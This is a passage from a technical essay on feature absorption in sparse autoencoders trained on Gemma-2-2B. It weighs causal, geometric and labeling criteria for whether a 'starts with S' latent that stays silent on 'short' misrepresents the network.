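The defense works for the decoder, but it doesn't justify inferring that a feature is absent when its latent is inactive, because "zero on the S axis" means "no S" in only one of the two systems. The comparison with unstable latents is also imperfect, because the sparsity penalty determines the result in absorption, whereas in the artificial plane every set of directions had the same loss and the result depended on the seed.

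### Random networks and single neurons

Another way to find out what a method contributes is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights. In many settings, these dictionaries scored about as well as those for trained networks, both on reconstruction and on how well automatically written descriptions predicted when latents fire. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a latent tracks something the network has learned.

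Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed comparison on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most latents were unstable, although their descriptions could still score highly. So stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones even when description scores don't. It helps less in distinguishing an absorbed dictionary from an unabsorbed one, since both describe a trained network and can be stable. The first-letter test doesn't transfer well to a random network, where there is no reason for tokens that begin with S to share a direction.

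Researchers could also work without a sparse autoencoder by studying individual neurons. If Cammarata is right that people can now understand most neurons, and Shone and Dunlap are right that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, researchers could study a network through units fixed by its architecture, with no added sparsity penalty. The neurons' labels would still depend on human judgment, but that weakness is different from the sparse autoencoder's, as Wimsatt's criterion requires.

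A useful check would be to find neurons in the early layers of Gemma-2-2B that write along the "starts with S" direction and see whether they fire on "short". If the neurons that fire on "seven" and "small" also fire on "short", the gap in the "starts with S" latent comes from the dictionary. If a separate neuron fires on "short" and writes both the word and its first letter, the network has a counterpart to the absorbing latent. Possibly no neuron is involved, because the network looks up a learned vector for each token before its first layer, and that vector may already contain the first letter.

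### Do different runs miss the same words?

The seed studies by Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all match latents by direction. They don't test whether "starts with S" latents from different runs fail to fire on the same words, which is the comparison that bears most directly on absorption. Matching decoder columns can't reveal this, because absorption leaves the general latent's column unchanged. Matching encoder rows might, since in the toy case a general latent that has lost "short" has encoder row $g - s_1$ and one that has lost "small" has encoder row $g - s_2$, and these have a cosine of 0.5. But in the TopK dictionaries trained on Gemma, the general latent's encoder row was nearly perpendicular to those of the specific latents, so two general latents could have similar encoder rows and still miss different words.

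The test would take little compute. Researchers would train several dictionaries that differ only in their seeds and, for each, list the S-words on which the general latent doesn't fire and another latent represents the first letter instead. If each dictionary misses 80 of 500 S-words, two random lists would share about 13 words, out of a possible 80. But absorbing a common word reduces the sparsity penalty more than absorbing a rare one, so all the runs would tend to miss common words. The fair baseline is therefore the overlap expected among words of similar frequency. The Gemma Scope collection can't be used for this test because it has only one seed.

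Width should be tested the same way. In the children's-story network, the general category included "Lily" and "Sue" at 300 latents but not at 1,000. If wider dictionaries only add exceptions, every word missed at one width should also be missed at the next larger width.

If the lists of absorbed words varied freely from run to run among equally common words, that would be strong evidence against an "other S-word" category in the network. Matching lists would be harder to interpret, since the runs share an objective that could itself produce the match, but they might still carry information about the network. An absorbing latent writes the word and its letter in a fixed proportion, so a word that every run absorbs may be one for which that proportion is unusually constant in the network.

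## Whether the network uses the general feature where the latent stays silent

Comparing dictionaries shows which gaps depend on the training method, but not how Gemma-2-2B processes "short". The causal criterion counts a dictionary as a distortion if its latents divide up the network's activity differently from the network's own computation. By this standard, latent 6510's silence on "short" is legitimate if later layers work out the word's first letter by a separate mechanism, and a distortion if they use the same "starts with S" information as for other S-words.

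### Interventions and proportional causes

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward proposed that X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention can affect Y only through X. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain, so the reading doesn't cause the storm. Ablating a latent is an attempt at this kind of intervention.

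Nobody can change the first letter of "short" without changing the word. An experimenter can remove the first-letter direction from an activation and leave everything else, but no text would produce the resulting activation, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* warns that edits may push a network outside its natural range.

Woodward's test also counts too many things as causes. In "Mental Causation" (1992), Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. He argued that the pigeon pecks because the triangle is red, not because it is scarlet, since it would have pecked at any other shade of red. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at scarlet, "red" would be too general. A cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning neither more specific nor more general than the effect requires.

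When the network answers "S", the property "starts with S" corresponds to red and "short" to scarlet. This requirement is too easy to meet if it applies to words, because any network that spells correctly answers "S" for exactly the S-words, even one that looks up each word separately in a table. The requirement therefore has to apply to the internal states that later layers respond to.

Which cause is proportional also depends on the effect. When the network predicts "story" after "short", the proportional cause is the word "short" itself. An unabsorbed dictionary has one latent suited to effects of the word and another suited to effects of the general feature, while an absorbed one has only the "short" latent for both.

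### Three hypotheses about "short"

Later layers could get the first letter of "short" in three ways:

- *Shared direction*: they read the same "starts with S" direction on "short" as on "seven".
- *Stored fact*: they use a fact stored for the token "short" alone, and whatever reads the shared direction on other S-words is off.
- *Both routes*: they use the shared direction and the stored fact, and either is enough.

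A toy calculation shows what each predicts. Let $x$ be the amount of the letter direction in the activation and $y$ the amount of everything specific to "short". For "seven", $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. For "short", both are 1. The three hypotheses then give these scores for the letter S:

$$\text{shared: } x \qquad \text{stored: } \max(0,\,x-y) + y \qquad \text{both: } \max(x,\,y)$$

In the stored-fact formula, the term $\max(0, x-y)$ handles S-words that have no stored fact, and it is zero on "short". The general latent's encoder computes this same term at complete absorption. If the network works this way, the latent's silence on "short" is accurate, because the corresponding term in the network is also zero.

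| Activation at "short" | Shared direction | Stored fact | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Letter and everything else removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the letter left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the letter removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Chanin and colleagues made versions of two of these edits. The score for S fell when they removed everything that latent 1085 writes, but not when they removed everything except its letter component. All three hypotheses predict both results. The second edit turns the activation into that of an ordinary S-word, on which even a network with a stored fact for "short" would read the letter direction. The second result does count against a version of "both routes" in which the two contributions add up, since losing one should then have lowered the score.

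The absorption rates for hundreds of dictionaries can't show which of the three hypotheses is right either, because the metric ablates whole latents. Ablating the latent for a word would lower the score for its first letter under all three. Removing only the letter direction would be more informative.

The network's architecture gives some reason to doubt that it relies on a stored fact alone. Attention heads carry the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, and apart from an overall rescaling, what a head copies from a word is a linear function of the activation there. So a head that picks up the letter direction on "seven" also picks it up on "short", if it attends to both words and the direction is present on both. Only an earlier nonlinear step could cancel the direction on "short".

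Training also puts little pressure on a language model to learn such a step. It has no sparsity penalty that would reward keeping the general feature off for "short", and a second source of the right answer does no harm. A shared direction, alone or alongside a stored fact, is therefore more likely than a stored fact alone, though this inference rests on how models are trained and not on an experiment.

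### Erasure and circuits

*Concept erasure* is one way to remove only the letter. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest linear change to a set of activations that leaves them with zero covariance with a label, so that no linear probe can recover the label. Researchers could fit this change on S-words other than "short" and then apply it to "short". If the score for S fell sharply, later layers would depend on the shared direction. If it didn't, the score could come from a stored fact alone or from both the fact and the direction. Researchers would then have to check whether the parts of the network that read the direction on other S-words are also active on the unedited "short". No published study seems to have tested erasure on absorbed words.

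The result could mislead in either direction. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that later parts of a language model can partly make up for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies with the input. The score might therefore not fall because later parts made up for the ablation, which they don't normally need to do. They also describe an intervention that overstates a part's importance. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing probably disturbs other circuits too.

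An edit can even create a route that the network never uses. The survey describes a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) that a small example can reproduce. Suppose direction $c$ varies with a concept but nothing reads it, while later layers read a perpendicular direction $o$ that is always zero on real text. A researcher takes an input with activation $-c$ and replaces its component along $(c+o)/\sqrt2$ with the component from an input with activation $c$. The edited activation is

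$$-c + (c + o) = o,$$

and the output changes, although $o$ plays no part in normal processing. A probe for first letters is less exposed to this problem than a direction chosen for its effect on the output, since training gives a probe no reason to put weight on a direction that is zero in all its data.

Studies of where models store spelling knowledge don't settle the question either. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) studied four models with about seven billion parameters each, including Gemma-7B. It trained nonlinear classifiers to predict a token's letters from its embedding, the learned vector that the network looks up before its first layer. Linear classifiers could not extract the letters. For three of the models, the nonlinear classifiers got the first letter right more than 80 percent of the time, but later letters were harder.

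In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, linear probes find the first letter in the layers after the embedding. If its embeddings resemble those of the larger models, its early layers may convert each token's identity into a position along a shared letter direction. In that case, the network would store a separate fact for "short" at the start and use the shared direction afterward. Latent 6510 describes activations at layer 3, so only what the network does after that point matters for this latent.

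Hiraoka and Inui also looked for spelling neurons, but they counted a neuron only if it was among the most influential 1 percent for at least three quarters of 1,000 sampled tokens. This rule excludes any neuron that stores the spelling of a single token, so their results can't be evidence against the network storing spellings this way.

### What the probe can and cannot show

The linear probe is the main evidence that the activation for "short" contains the first letter at all, but the probe also reflects a particular perspective. People chose its 26 labels and put uppercase and lowercase letters in the same class, although one Gemma Scope dictionary has a separate latent for each case of L. The prompts also contained spelling examples, so the network had already processed examples of the task before it reached the test word.

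The prompt may affect how much spelling information the activation holds. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a store of character information that doesn't depend on the prompt from a late signal that depends on the question. Researchers train dictionaries mostly on ordinary text, where the network may not use the first letter of either "short" or "seven". If so, the causal criterion doesn't apply to the letter on that text, and we can use it to judge latent 6510 only relative to a task in which spelling matters.

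Even on such a task, a network may not use information that a probe can decode. Hu and colleagues point to human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Language models may show the same gap when they count characters. *Character Information in Language Models* cites a study in which a probe correctly read a count of repeated tokens, but a late layer overwrote that count. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) likewise tests whether probes can recover letter counts from a model's internal states even if the model doesn't reliably use them in its answers.

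Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, measured this gap for general and specific concepts. They estimated a direction for each general concept, such as "part of France", in categories such as places, people and organisms. Their *accuracy* score is how often these directions identify the right general concept for a new example. For their *causality* score, they subtracted the "part of France" direction from the activation for a word such as "Paris", added the "part of Germany" direction, and checked whether the model now preferred Germany.

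Causality was usually lower than accuracy. In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy for organisms was 0.90 and causality was 0.65. In the larger Qwen3 14B, the figures were 0.80 and 0.12. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the failed edits was meant to make LeBron James a tennis player. The model may have a fact stored specifically for James, or the edit may have been too weak.

The probe would find the same letter direction under all three hypotheses, because the activation for "short" contains it in each case. The hypotheses differ only about what uses that direction. The probe result therefore rules out the claim that the activation has no information about S, but not the claim that later layers ignore the shared S direction on "short".

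### Specific concepts that contain general ones

If the vector for "short" includes the vector for "starts with S", the absorbing latent's decoder column may be correct. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposes that general and specific concepts are related in this way, so that the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a part perpendicular to it.

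They start from the requirement that adding the "animal" vector to an activation should make animal words more likely without favoring mammals over birds. At a network's last layer, the score of each possible next word is the dot product of the activation and that word's output vector. The "animal" vector must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word's output vector, or it would favor some animals over others. This means it is perpendicular to the difference between any two of those output vectors.

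Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, an earlier model than Gemma-2-2B, with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. In one test they added a direction pointing from "plant" to "animal". On average, this raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by about 5.1 and changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by only 0.06, though the change for individual reptile and mammal pairs varied by about 1.2 in either direction.

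In these terms, the absorbing latent's column $g + s$ is the correct vector for "short", and the general latent's column $g$ is the correct vector for "starts with S". The only error is in the general latent's encoder row, which is $g - s$ instead of $g$, so the latent does not fire on "short".

The Gemma measurements fit this account, because latent 1085 supplies about as much of the letter signal on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words. Park and colleagues' argument requires this, since "short" should count as an S-word as much as "seven" does. But their argument covers only the last layer, and latent 1085 is in layer 3.

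Park and colleagues recommended a different kind of dictionary, with one component for "animal" and another for what "mammal" adds to it. They suggested that these components would be easier to separate and just as easy to interpret. Such a dictionary has no absorption, so the geometry supports both sets of decoder columns and gives no reason for a general latent to go silent.

Later work found a similar pattern inside networks. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that the vectors for specific concepts had an average cosine of about 0.72 with the vectors for their general concepts, and that the difference between the two was roughly perpendicular to the general one. The absorbing latent's column in the toy experiments is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length, so it has a cosine of 0.71 with each.

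The pattern can also appear where there is no meaningful hierarchy. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* criticizes Park and colleagues' first step, which rescales the output vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. In a space with as many dimensions as words, this makes all the word vectors perpendicular to one another. Take two invented categories, "blegg" and "lant", and suppose that the words $a$, $b$ and $c$ are bleggs and that $a$ is also a lant. The vector for "blegg" is then $(a+b+c)/3$ and the vector for "lant" is $a$. Their difference is perpendicular to the "blegg" vector, just as the theory requires of "mammal" and "animal". The paper also found nearly perpendicular vectors for nonsense categories and for random output vectors in a space of realistic size.

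Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and a revised version added some. When the researchers replaced the general concept with a random one, the vectors were far from perpendicular. When they shuffled the output vectors among words, the perpendicularity at first remained, because every word in the specific category was still in the general one. Once they estimated the two concepts from separately sampled sets of words, it disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. So the geometry reflects meaning to some extent, but the first version of the test could not have shown this.

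A real pattern could still have a cause other than how the network uses the concepts. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They proved that this tendency alone produces an arrangement that separates broad categories first and finer ones later. They found this arrangement in word2vec, which learns word vectors from which words occur together, and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B.

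Their explanation fits animals better than spelling, since S-words have little reason to appear near one another. It still weakens any argument that infers from a feature's geometry that the network uses it. Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence from meaning categories in Pythia-160m. Pushing activations along a specific concept's direction raised the general category's score about as much as pushing along the general direction did.

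### If networks have no discrete features

All three hypotheses assume that "starts with S" is a feature the network either uses or doesn't use on "short". Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that a network consists of such features. Smith accepts that networks represent many properties as directions, but considers it speculative that everything a network computes takes this form. Smith also questions whether there is a natural list of simple concepts for directions to match. For example, it is unclear whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds.

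Smith borrows Dennett's distinction between *explicit* representation, where some part of a system stands for a fact, and *tacit* representation, where the system only behaves as if it knew the fact. A chess program may never make an illegal knight move even though no part of it represents the rule. Gemma-2-2B could likewise produce the letter S from many partial cues, none of which is a "starts with S" variable.

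If so, the causal criterion can't match latents to features one by one. Researchers could still use it to test which activations later layers treat alike when they produce a given output. For example, they could replace the S component with the T component in many S-words and record how often the network answers "T". If the edit worked as often on words that the general latent misses as on words that activate it, the dictionary would divide the words in a way that the network's computation doesn't. The result would be a matter of degree and would apply only to the task tested.

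It might also change from one task to another, because Smith thinks a direction's meaning depends on how the network uses it. In small models processing relative clauses, Smith saw several latents that helped track whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these latents seemed to mean something narrower when judged by the text that activated them most strongly across a whole dataset.

Someone who defends the absorbed dictionary by saying that the network has one feature for "short" and another for "other S-word" also assumes that the network has discrete features, so Smith's doubt applies to that defense too.

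## Whether a dictionary with absorption is accurate by its own standards

If a network has no discrete features, nobody can say what a faithful dictionary of it should contain. The own-standards criterion still applies, because it only requires that the claims researchers base on a dictionary pass the tests those researchers accept.

Absorption leaves a dictionary accurate as a *code* but not as a set of *labeled detectors*. A dictionary is a set of weights, so the claims to check are those made by the people who use it, and they use it in these two ways. As a code, it turns an activation into a short list of numbers from which the decoder can rebuild the activation. As a set of labeled detectors, it pairs each latent with a description, and people take the latent's firing to mean that the description fits the input.

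### Four words under two dictionaries

Take the words "sun", "sand", "short" and "dog", and suppose that only "short" has a latent of its own. As in the two-feature proof, the activation is $g$ for "sun" and "sand", $g + s$ for "short" and zero for "dog". The latents then have these activations:

| Word | General latent, no absorption | "Short" latent, no absorption | General latent, absorption | "Short" latent, absorption |
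|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| sand | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| short | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries are exact as codes, because reconstruction in that proof is perfect for any amount of absorption. If we use them as detectors, with the latents labeled "starts with S" and "short", each dictionary makes eight yes-or-no classifications, one for each latent on each word. All eight are correct without absorption, but absorption makes one wrong, because the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short".

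Someone who knows about the absorption can still recover the general feature with a simple rule: a word starts with S if the general latent or the absorbing latent fires. This gives the right answer for all four words. If there are $n$ absorbing latents, the rule needs a term for each:

$$\text{starts with S} \iff f_G > 0 \ \text{ or }\ f_{A_1} > 0 \ \text{ or }\ \dots\ \text{ or }\ f_{A_n} > 0$$

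In the TopK dictionaries for Gemma with an L0 of 40, absorption rose from 4 percent of tokens at a width of 4,000 to 41 percent at 65,000. For a letter with 500 tokens, that is 20 absorbed tokens in the narrow dictionary and 205 in the wide one. If each had its own latent, the letter's rule would grow from 21 terms to 206. The real rules may be shorter, since a latent like 1085 covers several spellings of a word. But every letter needs its own rule, and so does any other general feature that the "short" latent has absorbed. Chanin and colleagues therefore expect that describing a network's behavior may take many more latents than people had thought, which makes it harder to trace to a small circuit.

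The rule is also reliable only if the specific feature never occurs without the general one, which is true of spelling. In the toy run where the specific feature sometimes occurred alone, the rule would wrongly indicate that the general feature was present on each of those inputs.

### Is the label at fault?

The rule suggests a defense of the absorbed dictionary that nobody seems to have published in quite this form. On this view, the dictionary is accurate because it still contains all the information about the letter S, and the only error is the label "starts with S", which a person attached. If the label were "S-word other than 'short'", all eight answers would be right.

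Some descriptions of absorption already lean this way. Zhang and colleagues describe it as latents failing to fire on parts of their "declared concept", and people declare that concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines a concept as a set of inputs. By that definition, the inputs that make a latent fire always form a concept, even if people have no word for it, and the latent looks muddled only relative to a human vocabulary.

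*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) argues that when a latent's description doesn't match its firings, either the description is inaccurate or the latent fails to fire where it should. A neuron is part of the network, so a mismatch means its description is wrong, but a latent is a learned approximation of something in the network and can itself be inaccurate. This is a reason to doubt the defense, which assumes that the error is always in the description.

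The four words show why that assumption is doubtful. A careful person who labels latents by their strongest firings would label the general latent "starts with S" in both dictionaries, but the label would be false in the one with absorption. The labeling method is the same, so the difference comes from the dictionary. It is fair to criticize the method for not testing other S-words, which could have revealed the error, but skipping that test produces a wrong label only in the dictionary with absorption.

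### Why accurate rebuilding proves little

The defense also relies on the absorbed dictionary encoding activations without loss, which is a very low standard. An encoder could multiply every activation by a random invertible matrix, and the decoder could multiply by the inverse. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the numbers in between would be meaningless to a reader. Requiring sparsity rules out this scrambling but allows others, such as a dictionary with one latent for every possible input, numbered at random, which is as sparse as a dictionary can be.

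Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result about matching networks to algorithms. To argue that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers often find a reversible map from the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables, then swap the value of one variable between two inputs and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues showed that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, they got a perfect match for language models with random weights on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, which such models can't do.

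They say that restricting the map to linear functions removes the problem, though it also assumes that networks store information linearly. In the toy case, a linear map converts one dictionary into the other. Adding the absorbing latent's activation to the general latent's gives the general latent of the unabsorbed dictionary, and the "short" latent stays the same. So absorption changes a dictionary far less than scrambling does. But people know this because they can write down the translation, since the reconstruction error would be zero either way.

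Trained dictionaries show the same weakness. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. They gave each sparse autoencoder the correct width and L0. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common.

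They then trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some of the weights frozen at random values, or held close to them. On several standard tests these did nearly as well as ordinary dictionaries:

| Test | Partly random dictionaries | Ordinary dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
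| Editing one property without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the baselines is less random than it sounds, because each decoder column could turn up to about 37 degrees from its starting direction. That leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even so, a dictionary can pass these tests without finding the directions that a freely trained one would find.

### Where the rule comes from

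Writing the translation rule requires knowing which latents do the absorbing. For first letters, identifying them took a probe trained on labeled words, and for families such as weekdays, Dalili and Mahdavi likewise had to choose each family in advance. A shorter version of the rule takes the dot product of the rebuilt activation with $g$. It needs no list of absorbing latents, but someone has to supply $g$.

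The general concept can come from another dictionary rather than a person. Bussmann and colleagues found the gap at "Lily" by comparing a wide dictionary with a narrower one, whose female-names latent still fired on that name. This comparison still uses information from outside the wide dictionary, but a perspectivist should be comfortable with it because it amounts to checking one perspective from another.

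In the toy case, someone could find the absorbing latents from the dictionary alone. The columns of the two latents have a cosine of 0.71, and it is unusual for latents with such similar columns never to fire together. In Gemma, neither clue is strong. Latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, and two latents with related meanings could easily overlap that much without absorption. Never firing together is also normal. In a dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, the average latent fires on about 0.4 percent of tokens, so two unrelated latents with that frequency would fire together only about once in 74,000 tokens.

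*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* offers a more formal way to see what is missing. It treats a group of latents as picking out the inputs on which all of them fire, and it lists every set of inputs that some group can pick out. For the four words, the lists are:

| Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|
| all four words | all four words |
| sun, sand, short | sun, sand |
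| short | short |
| | no words |

The sets on the left are nested, with "short" inside the S-words and the S-words inside the whole vocabulary, which is the hierarchy the network's activations were built on. On the right, the set of S-words is missing, and the smallest available set that contains all three S-words also contains "dog". Relabeling the latents doesn't change this. Allowing "or" as well as "and" restores the set of S-words, but it also adds a great many other sets. A dictionary of 16,000 latents has about 128 million pairs, and the firings don't distinguish the pair that means "starts with S" from a pair that means "sun or dog".

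In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe the ideal dictionary as a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, and treat reconstruction as only a rough indicator that no concepts are missing. By this ideal, the absorbed dictionary fails if the concepts are "starts with S" and "short", because the absorbing latent carries both, but it passes if they are "short" and "S-word other than 'short'". They say that the evidence depends on how fine-grained the chosen concepts are, so here, too, someone has to choose the concepts before using the ideal to judge absorption.

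### A true label that is less useful

Listing the exceptions makes the label true but less useful. People want a "starts with S" latent so that they can use it on words they haven't checked, but a label that reads "starts with S, except 'short', 'small' and 78 others" only records what someone found by checking each word. Listing the exceptions is possible for first letters because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody could do it for Tian and colleagues' example of a latent for harmful requests, because there is no end to the requests people might write. If that latent fires on only an arbitrary part of them, studying it shows how the network handles that part rather than harmful requests in general.

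In practice, labels are too short to include exceptions. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M that had been hand-labeled by experts. The labels averaged three words. The experts had also added notes to 70 of the latents, and 39 of those notes contained hedges such as "mostly" or "except". Automatic pipelines that keep only the short label discard this information.

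McCann's main finding is that a true label often doesn't identify a latent. About 82 percent of the latents shared their label with at least one other, and 101 of them were labeled "plural nouns". Some of this overlap is expected, because the collection covers two models and many layers, and each layer might well have its own latent for plural nouns. But exceptions would help tell such latents apart. Two "starts with S" latents from different dictionaries may share a label and miss different words, so a label that lists the exceptions identifies the latent better but is less useful for predicting new cases.

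McCann proposes a test that scores labels on how well they distinguish similar latents. For each latent, it picks the others whose firings overlap most with it, then has a language model use the label to distinguish texts that activate the latent from texts that activate one of these neighbors. In principle this could catch absorption, because the label "starts with S" gives no reason to expect the general latent to fire on "sun" rather than "short". But the test would never compare the general latent with the absorbing one, because under complete absorption the two never fire together and their overlap is zero.

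### How often latents fire where they should

Tian and colleagues measured how common such failures are without relying on labels. They took 15 short texts that activate a latent, had a language model write ten new texts of the same kind, and calculated the share that activated the latent, which they call its *sensitivity*. In early trials, they also gave the model an automatic description of the latent, and the new texts then activated the latent less often. After looking at some samples, they think the descriptions were too general. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which proposes another way of writing descriptions, likewise found that the ones on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, tend to be broad.

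In a test of a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, 82 of the 1,347 latents with highly accurate descriptions (about 6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the new texts. Of these, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. To check whether the test texts were at fault, people compared 62 of the texts that had failed with the original examples, without knowing which kind of text they were rating. They judged 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate the latent.

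Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with width in Matryoshka dictionaries, even though that design greatly reduces absorption. This suggests that something else also makes wide dictionaries unreliable, which fits Tian and colleagues' description of absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity.

The test is not sensitive enough to detect most absorption. If the test words were a representative sample, a "starts with S" latent that fires on 420 of 500 tokens would score about 0.84, close to the average score for the widest dictionaries. A latent that misses one S-token in fifty would get a perfect score on ten texts about 82 percent of the time. The filtering also excluded 79 percent of the latents at the largest width, many of them because they fired too rarely.

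Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied rarer latents in TopK dictionaries they trained on GPT-2. They checked whether a latent that fires on a text still fires when the text is reworded. For latents that fire on 0.5 to 5 percent of tokens, sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number of latents allowed per token rose from 32 to 128. Reconstruction improved over the same range, with the widest dictionary's error falling from 1.35 to 0.89.

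Tian and colleagues found roughly the reverse, with sensitivity falling with width and rising slightly with L0, whereas Huang and colleagues found almost no effect of width. The studies differ in model, design and kind of test, and Huang and colleagues focused on rare latents, so both results could be right. The cause Huang and colleagues found also differs from absorption. Their rare latents were often only barely active, and a small change in wording made them inactive. In the TopK dictionaries for Gemma, absorbed general latents ranked hundreds of places too low to be active.

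Paraphrase is the wrong test for a spelling latent, because a "starts with S" latent should stop firing when "a short walk" is reworded as "a brief walk". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* makes the general point that a test should hold fixed whatever the description says matters, so a latent for a particular word need not keep firing when that word is replaced. The survey also grades the evidence for a description. Evidence is weak if the label is based only on selected examples, moderate if the description predicts whether the latent fires on new inputs, both those that fit it and those that don't, and stronger if the description also survives deliberate counterexamples and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

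By this scale, the label "starts with S" for latent 6510 has weak support from its top examples and fails on a common counterexample, "short". The label "S-word without a latent of its own" would do better, and might pass every grade. The survey adds that, given absorption, an inactive latent doesn't mean the information is absent. Researchers who accept this rule will never conclude from an inactive latent that "short" doesn't start with S, so the absorbed dictionary passes by their standards. But they also lose much of what they wanted detectors for, such as being able to rely on an inactive "deception" latent to rule out deception.
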